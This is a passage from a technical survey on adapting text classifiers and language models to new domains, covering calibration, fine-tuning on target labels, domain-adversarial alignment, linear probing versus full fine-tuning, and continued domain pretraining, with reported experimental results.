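Pall and Yadav set aside a tenth of the target posts, 625 from Reddit and 286 from Twitter, and chose the temperature T that made the true labels of those posts most probable. The best values were between 3.1 and 4.3 on Reddit and between 6.8 and 9.5 on Twitter, so a developer cannot fit T on one platform and reuse it on the other. Average calibration error across all four models and both platforms fell 88%, from 0.364 to 0.044.

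The classifier sorted posts about as well as before, with AUC changing by 0.009 on average. Dividing all of a post's scores by the same number cannot change which category scores highest. With more than two categories, it can slightly change how posts rank against each other, which may explain the small change in AUC.

Scaling brings BERT's average confidence close to its accuracy, which is useful if a person reviews the uncertain cases. It doesn't help anyone who needs the classifier's answers to be right, because BERT still gets more than half of the tweets wrong.

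### Training on a few hundred target posts

The same labelled posts help more as training data. Pall and Yadav fine-tuned each model for three more passes over them, which raised AUC by 0.216 on average. BERT's AUC rose from 0.642 to 0.819 on Reddit and from 0.598 to 0.770 on Twitter. Calibration error fell to between 0.02 and 0.10, usually slightly higher than with temperature scaling but far lower than before fine-tuning.

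One model's score rose from 0.611 to 0.961 after training on only 286 tweets. Excluding that result, the average gain is 0.197. Pall and Yadav ran this experiment once per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all eight combinations of model and platform improved by at least 0.166.

Fine-tuning on labelled tweets teaches the models both how people write on Twitter and the rule that anger counts as stress, so the improvement does not show which of these they had been missing. Pall and Yadav also report no model trained on the target posts alone, so it is unclear how much the original 35,556 posts contributed.

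More labeled data from the target platform does not always help. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on 320 randomly chosen comments from the new platforms, its macro F1 fell from 0.438 to 0.372. They attribute the drop to overfitting, which is plausible because they made ten passes over a very small dataset. Training on 320 "hard" comments instead raised the score to 0.540, partly because a higher share of those comments were offensive. When the two sets had the same size and the same share of offensive comments, the scores were 0.478 for hard comments and 0.413 for random ones.

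Finding the 320 hard comments must have required labelling more than 320 comments. Ren and colleagues defined hard comments as those the detector had got wrong, either with high confidence or with almost none, and someone has to label a comment to find out that the detector got it wrong. The improved detector caught 61% of offensive comments on Weibo, up from 34%, but it also raised more false alarms, and its overall accuracy there fell from 71% to 65%.

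Labeling randomly chosen posts worked better for Shubeli and colleagues, who tested six transfers between three hate-speech datasets and made three passes over the target posts. Average AUC was 0.672 without target labels, 0.765 with 200 and 0.891 with 2,000. Two hundred labels are enough for a clear improvement, but good performance can require ten times as many.

### Why matching the texts cannot fix the labels

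Many methods try to manage without target labels. A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, published in 2010, shows what these methods can hope to achieve. For any classifier h in a set H of possible classifiers,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d depends only on the texts. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and half of d is the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

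To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Whenever h is wrong on a target text, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

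With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 10 points and a λ of 2%, the target error is at most 17%. Suppose instead that two platforms have exactly the same mix of texts, so d is zero, but the right label differs for 40% of them. Every classifier must mislabel each of those texts on at least one platform, so λ is at least 40%, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source mislabels 40% of the target texts. Matching the texts more closely cannot help, because they already match. A developer without target labels cannot measure λ or tell from the data that it is large.

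Domain-adversarial alignment is meant to reduce d. The best-known version is DANN, which did not help with the Amazon reviews. It trains a network that computes features, a classifier that predicts labels from them, and a discriminator that uses the same features to predict which domain a text came from. Training improves the discriminator, but DANN reverses the sign of the training signal as it passes from the discriminator back to the feature network, so the features change in the direction that makes the discriminator worse. Training the classifier on labelled source examples keeps the features useful for the task. Ideally, the features end up showing whether a review is positive but not where it was posted.

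A discriminator's error rate e also gives a rough estimate of d, called the proxy A-distance, which equals 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Ren and colleagues measured distances from COLD of 0.96 for Zhihu, 1.32 for Tieba, 1.67 for Weibo and 1.69 for Xiaohongshu. The detector's F1 scores fall as the distance grows, which fits the idea that distance hurts performance. But distance is a poor guide to the size of the loss, because Weibo and Xiaohongshu are almost equally far from COLD, yet the score on Weibo was twice the score on Xiaohongshu.

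Alignment can make a classifier worse if the label proportions differ between platforms. Depression accounted for 56.6% of Pall and Yadav's Kaggle posts and 6.6% of their Reddit comments. If a method made the features perfectly alike on both platforms, any classifier using those features would predict depression equally often on each. Its error rates for depression on the two platforms would then add up to at least 50 percentage points. In the theorem's terms, alignment would have removed d but raised λ.

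### What alignment achieved in practice

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested alignment on sentiment classifiers. They kept each pretrained model frozen and trained a small network on its features, using about 72,000 labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews. The targets were 872 sentences from film reviews and 93 from financial news. They tried both DANN and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which penalises the distance between the two domains' average features after a mathematical transformation.

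On film reviews, macro F1 without alignment was already between 0.856 and 0.928, depending on the pretrained model, so there was little to repair. DANN changed it by −0.018 to +0.001, and MMD by −0.020 to +0.003. The features probably transferred well because people praise and condemn films in much the same words that they use for restaurants and products.

Results on financial news varied more. The first three models in the table are general-purpose Qwen3 models of different sizes. FinBERT is BERT with further pretraining on financial text.

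| Frozen model | No alignment | DANN | MMD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 |
| FinBERT | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

The smallest model improved a lot, but its starting score of 0.309 is close to the 0.28 it would get by labeling every sentence negative, so the classifier was probably giving nearly every sentence the same label. Alignment may have done little more than correct that bias.

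FinBERT lost 10.6 points with DANN. Tran and colleagues think this is because DANN trains the network on top to ignore the features that mark a sentence as financial, and FinBERT needs those same features to judge the sentence well. FinBERT's best score, 0.978, came from a method that pulls together the features of source reviews with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels, without matching domains.

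These results are only suggestive. The test had just 93 sentences, so one mistake changes accuracy by about a percentage point, and most figures come from a single run. The 8-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to 0.118 across its three runs. The test probably also favoured alignment, because the alignment methods trained on the unlabelled text of the test sentences. Tran and colleagues suggest matching domains only when the pretrained model knows little about the target, which is a sensible rule of thumb but needs a bigger test.

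### Borrowing labels from a larger model

Other methods that use only unlabelled target text also achieved little in the hate-speech transfers that Shubeli and colleagues studied. Continued pretraining raised average AUC from 0.672 to 0.711. Training BERT on its own confident predictions lowered AUC to 0.647, presumably by reinforcing its mistakes.

Asking a larger model for labels did work. Shubeli and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 whether each target post was hateful, phrasing the question in ten ways and averaging the answers. LLaMA-3 reached an AUC of 0.874. BERT, which takes much less compute to run, reached 0.861 after training on LLaMA-3's high-confidence labels. Unlike alignment, this method adds outside information about what the labels should be.

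The outside information uses a broader definition of hate than some of the datasets do, because several of the ten questions were about posts that were "offensive or hateful". On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the platform Gab, 35% of LLaMA-3's confident labels were wrong, and 99% of those errors were false alarms. On Davidson, which has a looser standard, only 7% were wrong.

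Human labels can correct this, and fewer are needed when LLaMA-3 labels the data first. With 200 human labels added to LLaMA-3's, average AUC was 0.865, compared with 0.765 for 200 human labels alone. With 2,000 human labels, the best combination for each transfer averaged 0.914. That average is slightly inflated because Shubeli and colleagues picked the combinations after seeing the test results. The best single method scored 0.906.

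These public datasets may have been in LLaMA-3's training data. To check whether this overlap explains the gains, Shubeli and colleagues used OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. They took another dataset, ToxiGen, and removed every text that had a match in OLMo's training data. Labels from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model still raised BERT's AUC from 0.632 to 0.839. Labels from the 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 0.371, worse than guessing, because that model tended to rate harmless texts as more hateful than hateful ones. Comparing its labels with a small set of human labels would have exposed the problem before any training.

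Even with 2,000 human labels, BERT did not always match LLaMA-3. Shubeli and colleagues ran most of their experiments on training and test sets they had made from HatEval's training tweets, but they also used the official test set. There, LLaMA-3 scored 0.763, while BERT, trained on LLaMA-3's labels and 2,000 human ones, scored 0.657 or 0.683, depending on which dataset it had started from. Tweets with certain hashtags and terms are labeled hateful at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets, so some of what BERT learned from the human labels may have been wrong for the test tweets.

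## Is it better to retrain a model's features or to reuse them?

A developer who has labelled data from one platform and plans to use the model on others can retrain the model's features (full fine-tuning) or keep them fixed and train only a linear classifier on top (linear probing). Fine-tuning usually fits the source data better, but it can damage features that the target data needs. This damage is often large on images. On text, probing alone has done worse than fine-tuning even on new domains, and probing before fine-tuning has brought only small gains.

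### What pretrained weights contribute

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, started with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs. They fine-tuned it on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays, and trained the same network from random weights for comparison. Pretraining helped on all four, and most on photographs, as one would expect if the network was reusing features it had learned from other photographs. But feature reuse seemed an incomplete explanation, because pretraining also helped on line drawings and X-rays, which look nothing like the images in ImageNet.

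To separate the causes, Neyshabur and colleagues cut each image into square blocks and shuffled them. The blocks ranged in size from the whole image to a single pixel. Shuffling single pixels destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of pixel values. As the blocks shrank, the pretrained network lost much of its advantage in final accuracy on photographs and clip art, so feature reuse probably accounts for much of that advantage. There was no such trend on line drawings.

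Training speed followed a different pattern. The pretrained network learned about equally fast at every block size, while the network with random weights slowed down drastically as the blocks shrank. Pretrained weights therefore speed up training even when the shapes they detect are useless. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the speedup to low-level statistics of the data, meaning the pixel values that survive shuffling. Weights that are simply well scaled might also speed up training.

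They also compared features before and after fine-tuning on X-rays, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last group of layers, so fine-tuning kept much of the early processing and rebuilt the rest. Networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights still ended up close together and made similar mistakes. This supports Seligmann and colleagues' suspicion that their averaged models were too alike to help on Amazon reviews.

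### Ten tests on images

The output layer uses features from the last layers, so it matters whether retraining those features helps on unfamiliar data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with LP-FT, a two-step method that trains the output layer on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole model.

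| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of six | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out-of-distribution, average of ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close imitation of it | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

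Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing in-distribution but 7 points lower out-of-distribution. LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning) beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution, with a similar amount of compute.

Most of the 7-point gap comes from three of the ten tests, where probing led by 18 to 24 points. These are the sketch test in the table, a test on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and a test on photographs that classifiers mislabel unusually often. On the other seven, probing led by an average of 1.2 points, and it lost on the two datasets designed to resemble the training data closely. Probing is therefore much better only when the shift is large. LP-FT was more dependable, matching or beating full fine-tuning on all ten tests.

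Better pretrained models have since made frozen features more useful. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 82.8% average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet with a probe trained on 16 images per category. The best reported method for CLIP, an older model that Kumar and colleagues also used, averages 61.6%.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

A model with three weights is enough to show how the damage can occur. Suppose a model scores how favourable a review is. Let x1 measure praise typical of restaurant reviews, such as "delicious", and let x2 measure praise typical of film reviews, such as "gripping". The model combines them into one feature, b1x1 + b2x2, and the output layer multiplies that feature by v:

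prediction = v(b1x1 + b2x2)

Pretraining has set b1 and b2 to 1, so the model treats both kinds of praise as equally strong. The true score is x1 + x2, which means the right value of v is 1. But the developer has labels only for restaurant reviews, in which x2 is always zero.

Linear probing keeps b1 and b2 fixed and adjusts v until the predictions fit, which happens at v = 1. The model's predictions are then correct for film reviews too, even though its training data included none.

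Full fine-tuning changes all three weights, and the new output layer usually starts with random or zero weights. Take v = 0. The training error is proportional to (vb1 − 1)². If the training steps are very small, the weights change at these rates, where c is a positive constant:

dv/dt = −c(vb1 − 1)b1

db1/dt = −c(vb1 − 1)v

db2/dt = 0

The weight b2 never changes, because x2 is zero in every training example. Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b1 makes their right-hand sides equal. So v² and b1² change at the same rate, and b1² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when vb1 = 1, so b1 = 1/v. Substituting that gives

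1/v² − v² = 1

The solution is v² = 0.618, which makes v = 0.786 and b1 = 1.272.

The product of v and b1 is 1, so the model makes no errors on restaurant reviews. On film reviews it predicts 0.786 where the right answer is 1, because b2 is still 1. Training changed both b1 and v to fit the restaurant reviews, but only the change in v affects predictions on film reviews.

Starting from v = 2 causes the opposite error. Then b1² − v² stays at −3, and training ends with v = 1.82 and b1 = 0.55, so the model predicts 1.82 on film reviews. Probing first gives v = 1, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning does not change the features.

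Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.786 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, in models with two linear layers, full fine-tuning has some error on unfamiliar inputs throughout training if the pretrained features are good enough and the output layer starts at random. Their proof that LP-FT avoids this error covers only perfect features.

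The evidence for this mechanism in real networks is mixed. It fits the theory well that full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing, even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose when to stop fine-tuning. They also measured how far features moved when they fine-tuned a network on animal photographs. The average was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Features for unfamiliar animals therefore moved almost 90% as far as those for familiar ones, but in the toy model the feature for unfamiliar inputs does not move at all. With LP-FT, both distances were roughly 20 times smaller.

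The toy model also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the same input has the same right answer everywhere. Suppose a new user discounts praise for films, so that the right answer for them is 0.75. The distorted model, at 0.786, is then closer to that answer than the probe, at 1. Protecting features preserves what the model learned in pretraining, but it cannot adapt the model to a person whose standards differ.

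### Does the same happen with text?

The closest test on text is by Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, to sort 3,000 Amazon reviews into three sentiment categories. They then tested it on more Amazon reviews and on three other collections: DynaSent (sentences that are hard for sentiment models), SemEval (tweets), and SST-5 (sentences from film reviews).

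| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| LP-FT | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |
| LoRA | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% |
| Probing, then LoRA | 88.2% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 72.3% |

Unlike on images, probing did worse than full fine-tuning on all three new collections, and was almost 16 points behind on film reviews. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on two of the three by about a point each, but its scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.7 points across five runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. LoRA was the best method on DynaSent and SemEval.

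Probing probably failed because the frozen features were not as good as Kumar and colleagues' theory requires. RoBERTa learned its features by filling in masked words, and a linear layer may be unable to extract sentiment from them reliably. Probing also did poorly on other tasks without any shift. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, probing scored 57.7% and full fine-tuning 74.7%. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, however, frozen features transferred well from product reviews to film reviews.

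Limiting how far the features move also does not guarantee good results on new text. On the film reviews, features moved by an average of 18.4 under full fine-tuning, 8.7 under LoRA, and only about 1.9 under both LP-FT and probing followed by LoRA. Of these four methods, LP-FT had the best accuracy and probing followed by LoRA had the worst. The differences in accuracy are small, but they do not suggest that less movement means better transfer.

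### Kernel accounts of fine-tuning

Tomihari and Sato explain why LP-FT moves features so little by using the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing small changes to a network. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the changes in its weights. To a first approximation, training on text x_i then changes the output for text x by

learning rate × K(x, x_i) × error on x_i

The kernel K measures how strongly training on one text affects the output for another. Tomihari and Sato split it into two parts. The first comes from adjusting the output layer and depends only on how similar the two texts' features are. The second comes from adjusting the features and contains the output layer's weights, V, twice, because the error signal passes through V to reach the features and the changed features pass through V again to reach the output.

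The change in the features themselves contains V only once. If V doubles, each training step moves the features twice as far but changes the output four times as much, so the same change in output takes half as much movement. Probing makes V much larger: on the Amazon reviews, its overall size was about 1 after full fine-tuning and about 120 after probing. Probing also leaves smaller errors to correct. An oversized v was harmful in the toy model because that model had to predict a number. A classifier only has to give the right category the highest score, and enlarging all the scores equally does not change which one is highest.

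Larger scores make the model more confident. On a set of yes-or-no questions, calibration error was 0.189 for LP-FT and 0.136 for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.024 and 0.018. However, Tomihari and Sato chose the temperatures using data similar to the test data. A new platform would probably need its own temperature, as it did in Pall and Yadav's work.

The kernel account is accurate only if fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, encouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

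(λ/2) × (distance from the pretrained weights)²

They trained LoRA adapters for RoBERTa-base with different values of λ. On a sentiment task, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. Accuracy on a test of grammatical judgement went from 79.7% to 79.6%. Accuracy did not fall noticeably until λ = 50, where it dropped by about 2 points on sentiment and 5 on grammar. Much smaller changes to the weights were thus enough to learn these tasks.

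It is less clear that the penalty made fine-tuning more linear. On the sentiment task, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation was 2.79 with no penalty, rose to 3.40 at λ = 0.1 and fell to 2.30 at λ = 10. The accuracy figures are all in-distribution, so they do not show whether staying close to the pretrained weights helps on new domains.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also computed the kernel from 32 examples before training, to see whether it could predict the results. They used its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which is high when a model learns some patterns much faster than others. When they trained the same layers on four tasks, accuracy was higher on tasks with a lower condition number. The condition number was little help in choosing which layers to train, since that choice changed accuracy by less than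 a point within any one task.

Kernel accounts are also limited in principle. As *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out, a network stops behaving like a fixed kernel once training builds new features, which is when retraining can help most.

### Getting more from frozen features

A probe on the last layer may miss information that the frozen model contains. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough way of using RoBERTa-large without changing its pretrained weights. They inserted each text into several templates, such as the text followed by "It was" and a blank, and collected features from the top 12 layers. They then calculated the weights of many simple classifiers directly from the labelled data and selected or averaged the best ones.

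With 512 labels, a last-layer probe averaged 87.2% on eleven datasets, full fine-tuning 93.2% and the new method 93.8%. Uddin and colleagues had developed the method on those datasets, so the results on six others are a fairer test. On those six, the probe averaged 63.0%, full fine-tuning 70.2% and the new method 70.7%. With 8,192 labels, full fine-tuning was slightly better than the new method on the same six, averaging 74.3% compared with 73.9%. So most of the gap between probing and full fine-tuning came from how the probe used the features rather than from the features themselves.

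The new method was especially useful with few labels. With 16 per category, it beat full fine-tuning by 5.3 points on the eleven development datasets. But on the six other datasets, fine-tuning the model through a template beat it by 0.5 points with 512 labels and 1.3 points with 8,192. Uddin and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from adapting the features. Their method also runs the model 17 times for every text it classifies. They trained and tested on the same kinds of text, so it is unknown whether the method would also close the 16-point gap on film reviews.

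Pretrained features matter even when a developer retrains every weight. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary new facts built on old ones. For example, they replaced each city's continent with an animal, so that Paris was paired with "crab", and tested whether the model also gave "crab" for Munich, which they had left out of training. They tested 70 relations in 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

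The best predictor of success was how well a linear probe could extract the original relation, such as a city's continent, before fine-tuning. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with accuracy on the left-out items at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These results suggest that full fine-tuning mostly builds on features that are already easy to use, though they do not prove causation.

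Retraining can also leave old features usable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in four base models, then ran the same probes on later versions that developers had trained to reason or follow instructions. The direction that separates the two kinds of request had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. This result covers a single distinction, and narrow fine-tuning may do more harm, since it often erodes general abilities. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, attribute that erosion to interference between features.

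### When retraining is worth it

Freezing the features makes most sense when they are good, the target is very different from the source and labels are scarce. A developer can easily check whether the features are good by comparing a probe with a fine-tuned model on held-out source data. A large gap, like the one RoBERTa-base had on judging whether one sentence follows from another, means the probe is missing something the task needs.

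Retraining is better when the features are weak or the target closely resembles the source. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could beat probing even out-of-distribution when they used an older pretrained model with worse features. More labels also favour retraining, at least in-distribution. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning did better on all eleven image datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per category.

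LP-FT is a sensible default between retraining features and reusing them, but it still needs data. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole image model on little target data often made it worse, even after probing. On text, probing first can prevent some failed training runs. In one of Tomihari and Sato's sentiment tests, LoRA averaged 94.2% after probing, but without probing it scored 50.9% in all five runs, as if it had given every sentence the same label.

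In-context learning changes no weights, but that does not make it robust either. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning did better on the language the model had learned. On altered versions of that language, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the version closest to the original.

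The method that performs best on source data may not perform best on the target, so a developer needs some labelled target texts to compare the candidates. With 100 texts, a measured accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a gap as large as the one between probing and fine-tuning on film reviews, but far too small to choose between full fine-tuning and LP-FT.

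## Does further pretraining on a new domain's text help, and when should it start?

Further pretraining on a domain's text helps most when the model is small and the domain was rare in its original training data. Large recent models gain less, probably because they have already trained on much of the same text. Timing also matters. In two sets of experiments from March 2026, models learned a domain better by training on its text mixed with general text than by training on the domain text alone at the end.

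### Adapting RoBERTa to four domains

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested two kinds of continued pretraining on RoBERTa, which had already trained on 160 gigabytes of general text. Domain-adaptive pretraining uses a large collection of text from a whole field, in this case biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles or Amazon reviews. Each of the four collections was 11 to 48 gigabytes, and the model went through it once. Task-adaptive pretraining uses only the texts in a task's own training set, without their labels. These sets are small, so the model went through them 100 times, with different words masked each time.

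Gururangan and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. The last column is a control in which they trained RoBERTa further on text from an unrelated domain, such as product reviews for a biomedical task.

| Task | No further pretraining | Domain text | Task text | Domain, then task | Unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
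| Biomedical: links between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Biomedical: roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purposes of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| News: partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| News: topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
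| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Reviews: sentiment about films | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Further pretraining on domain text raised the average score by 2.8 points. More than half of that gain came from the citation task, which had only 139 test examples, and the average gain on the other seven tasks was 1.4 points. The two scientific fields gained more than news and reviews, as expected, because their vocabulary overlaps least with RoBERTa's original training text. On news, further pretraining made RoBERTa slightly worse at predicting masked words. Training on an unrelated domain lowered five of the eight scores, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

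Further pretraining on a task's own text gave better results than pretraining on domain text on five tasks, even though it was about 60 times faster. But the benefits don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. When RoBERTa trained further on the texts from the abstracts task, it scored 80.4 on the chemicals and proteins task, lower than with no further pretraining.

Closely matching text can also help more than a much larger collection. With only 500 labelled examples for the abstracts task, Gururangan and colleagues' model scored 79.3 without further pretraining. Training on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised the score to 82.5, and training instead on 27 megabytes of unlabelled text from the task's own source raised it to 83.4. Where no such text was available, they searched the biomedical papers for the 500 sentences most similar to each training example, and training on those gave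 81.7.

All these tests used the same kind of text for fine-tuning and testing, so they provide little evidence about moving a fine-tuned classifier to a new platform. Continued pretraining has helped less with such moves, giving a small improvement in Shubeli and colleagues' hate-speech transfers and none on reviews by unseen Amazon users in Sagawa and colleagues' tests.

### Medical models against their own base models

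Developers have since applied the same idea to much larger models, especially in medicine. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical models of 7 to 70 billion weights with the general models they were built from. Most of the medical models had been trained further on research articles or on medical questions and answers.

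Jeong and colleagues found problems with the evidence for the improvements that developers had reported. Some developers had compared their model only with models of a different size or design. Others had used the same prompt for every model, although a small change in wording can raise one model's score and lower another's. None had tested whether the differences could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model and ran such tests.

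On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%, and the rest were ties. The first version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered seven medical models and mostly exam-style questions. In that version, the medical model won 12.1% of comparisons and lost 38.2%. Fine-tuning each pair on the task itself gave the medical models a small average advantage of 1.6 points on exam-style questions, but no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

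Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may have already trained on the same medical text. Another reason may be the choice of text. Unlike research articles, clinical notes are full of abbreviations and grammatical errors, so a model can train on a lot of medical text without training on anything like a doctor's notes.

Medical models do better in more recent comparisons. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) scored 61 models by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others across a set of medical benchmarks. Google's MedGemma had a higher win rate than Gemma 3, its general base model, at both sizes tested: 0.378 against 0.321 with 4 billion weights, and 0.502 against 0.461 with 27 billion. Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion weights, scored about the same as its base on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) and higher on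 open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). However, developers train medical models in different ways, many with more than continued pretraining, so these results do not show how much the further pretraining contributed.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, isolated that contribution more cleanly. They filtered 7.3 million medical documents out of a collection of German web pages and trained three models on them for two passes. Average accuracy on four sets of German medical questions rose as follows:

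| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 49.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 73.5% |

The gain for the largest model is about the size of the standard error, so it may be noise. Doll and colleagues then merged each adapted model with its original version, interpolating between their weights to restore the adapted model's ability to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose the merged Qwen model's answers over the original's 66% of the time. For the 24-billion-weight model, it chose the original's answers more often. Doll and colleagues had not tuned their settings for the larger model, which may partly explain this result.

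The newest direct comparisons, from July 2026, also show a smaller benefit for larger models. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the 4-billion-weight version of MedGemma, a medical model, made better diagnoses than the general model Gemma 3 in most of eight specialties. At 27 billion weights, MedGemma still did better in some specialties but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models appraise biomedical articles, reports a significant difference for only one pair of specialised and general models.

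Comparisons between unrelated models are much less informative. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, several general models matched or beat most of the medical ones, but the general models were often newer and larger. This result does not show that medical training was ineffective, as the paper acknowledges.

### Mixing in the domain from the start

All these medical models had finished general pretraining before their medical training began. In March 2026, a team at DatologyAI tested an earlier start. The company works on training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice and timing of data matter.

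The team pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens each. The standard model's tokens all came from Dolma, a general text collection, while the other models' tokens included a small share from a specialised domain, which the team calls specialised pretraining. The team then fine-tuned every model on the domain text alone, stopping when each did best on held-out text so that neither approach was disadvantaged by too few or too many passes.

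There were three domains: music (mostly tunes in a text notation), chemistry and mathematical proofs. Each had only about 300 million tokens, so the model had to train on the same text repeatedly. The number of repetitions is

E = Tδ / |D|

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ is the share that comes from the domain, and |D| is the number of tokens in the domain set. With δ at 5%, the model trains on 10 billion domain tokens, which means going through the set about 33 times. With δ at 2%, it goes through about 13 times.

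The main measure was loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of held-out domain text. The table compares the mixed models with the standard one after fine-tuning.

| Domain | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

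A saving of 1.75 times means the mixed model needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to match the loss the standard model reached with 200 billion. For the last column, the team pretrained a standard model with 3 billion weights and measured how far its loss fell below the standard 1-billion model's. Early mixing closed 81% of that gap on music, and on proofs it gave the smaller model a lower loss than the larger one.

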